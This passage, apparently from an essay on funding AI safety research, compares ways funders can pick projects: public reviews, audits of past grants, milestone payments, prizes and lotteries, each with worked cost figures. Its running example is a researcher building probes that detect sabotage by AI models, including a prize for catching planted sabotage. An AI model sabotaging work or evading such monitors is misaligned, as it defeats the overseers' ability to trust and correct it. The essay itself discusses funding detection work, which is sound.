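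Employees of AI companies have a different conflict. They may be the only people who know whether a company would install the probes, but they can't always say. They might be too lenient on projects that suit their employer, or too harsh on ones that could embarrass it. They might also recommend that philanthropists pay for work the company would otherwise have funded itself. Funders could still ask them what would stop a company from using a tool, but exclude them from decisions on projects that test their employer's models.

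### Public reviews and audits

Publishing reviews is one way to find good reviewers outside the usual circles. *We're building grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) describes a public database where experienced reviewers explain their top picks and others can comment. The plan was to publish every application, review and decision in its first $1 million round, and people who consistently write good reviews might later get money to make grants of their own. Brooks also wants AI to sort incoming applications and flag organisations that are running short of money.

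Other donors could then reuse a specialist's review of the probes instead of asking for their own. But a junior researcher may hesitate to publicly criticise someone who could later employ her. Brooks acknowledges that negative comments could hurt people and that applicants might try to game the platform or turn it into a popularity contest. He mentions the option of showing criticism only to verified funders, which would make reviewers franker but leave applicants unable to respond.

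A public record also lets readers judge how well a reviewer argues long before they can tell whether the reviewer is right. Reviewers could make the record more informative by adding predictions that can be checked soon, such as a 70% chance that the probes will detect sabotage in a small model within six months. But the first round funded only 33 projects, so a reviewer who had assessed a third of them could be judged on only eleven results.

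Funders could learn faster by auditing their past grants. Suppose a funder has independent experts examine 50 randomly chosen grants and finds that 60% were strong. The margin of error would be about 14 percentage points, small enough to distinguish its reviewers from the less accurate kind, whose approvals were strong only 36% of the time. At five hours per grant, the audit would take 250 hours. It should also include some rejected projects that found money elsewhere, or the funder would never discover the good ones it had turned down. The auditors could determine whether the methods worked and whether anyone used the results, but they would find it nearly as hard as the original reviewers did to judge how much the research had reduced the risk from AI.

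### Milestones and payment after results

Milestones let a funder see some evidence before paying in full. The funder could give our researcher $20,000 for two months, then the other $40,000 if her probes work on small models. If half of such projects fail at that first step, the average cost falls from $60,000 to $40,000, so the same budget can start 50% more projects.

She would carry more of the risk, since she might have no income after two months. Someone who understands the results would also have to review them promptly. If her update waited 29 days, the median response time at the Long-Term Future Fund, she could spend a month unpaid even though the probes had worked. Milestones are therefore more useful to a funder that already has technical reviewers, and they work best when both sides agree beforehand on what counts as success.

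A funder can also pay only after the work is done. Carnehl and colleagues explain that this suits problems with a clear solution. The Wolfskehl Prize, announced in 1908 for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, went to Andrew Wiles in 1997 once mathematicians had accepted his proof. When nobody can say in advance what success would look like, as in much basic research, Carnehl and colleagues think paying at the start may motivate researchers better than a prize.

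For probes, a funder could offer a prize to the first team whose method catches a set share of planted sabotage in a large model. Nobody would need to write an impact story, and an unknown researcher would have the same chance as a famous one. But teams would design their probes to pass the test, and these might miss kinds of sabotage the test left out. Competition can also make people hurry. Carnehl and colleagues cite evidence from structural biology that researchers finish the projects with the most potential for recognition faster, and do them less well. A prize also couldn't replace a grant like hers, only add to it, because she needs money to live on while she works.

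### Lotteries above a bar

If reviewers can't rank the projects that pass their checks, a funder could choose among them by lottery. This would save evaluators' time and give an applicant with no connections the same chance as the others who passed. Applicants would also have less reason to exaggerate, because a grander claim wouldn't improve the chances of a proposal that already passes, though they would still be tempted to exaggerate to pass.

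Carnehl and colleagues agree that a lottery can save on evaluation, but doubt that it encourages people to write better proposals. The added chance may also attract weaker applicants. The European Research Council discourages such applicants in some of its competitions by barring those it rejects at an early stage from reapplying for two years. Two years would be a very long time in AI safety, and such a ban would be especially unfair to people rejected by mistake.

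Whether a lottery is worth using depends on how much another review would add. Suppose the better reviewer has approved 24 proposals, 60% of them strong, and the funder can afford 12. A lottery would fund about 7.2 strong projects on average. If the less accurate reviewer also read all 24 and the funder backed 12 that he approved, about 69% of them, or 8.3, would be strong. About one more strong project is worth 48 hours of reading when grants are $60,000 each. For grants of $3,000, the reading could cost more than it saved, so a lottery would make more sense. A lottery would also make sense for larger grants if a second reviewer did no better than chance, as seems nearly true of scores close to the cut-off at the National Institutes of Health.
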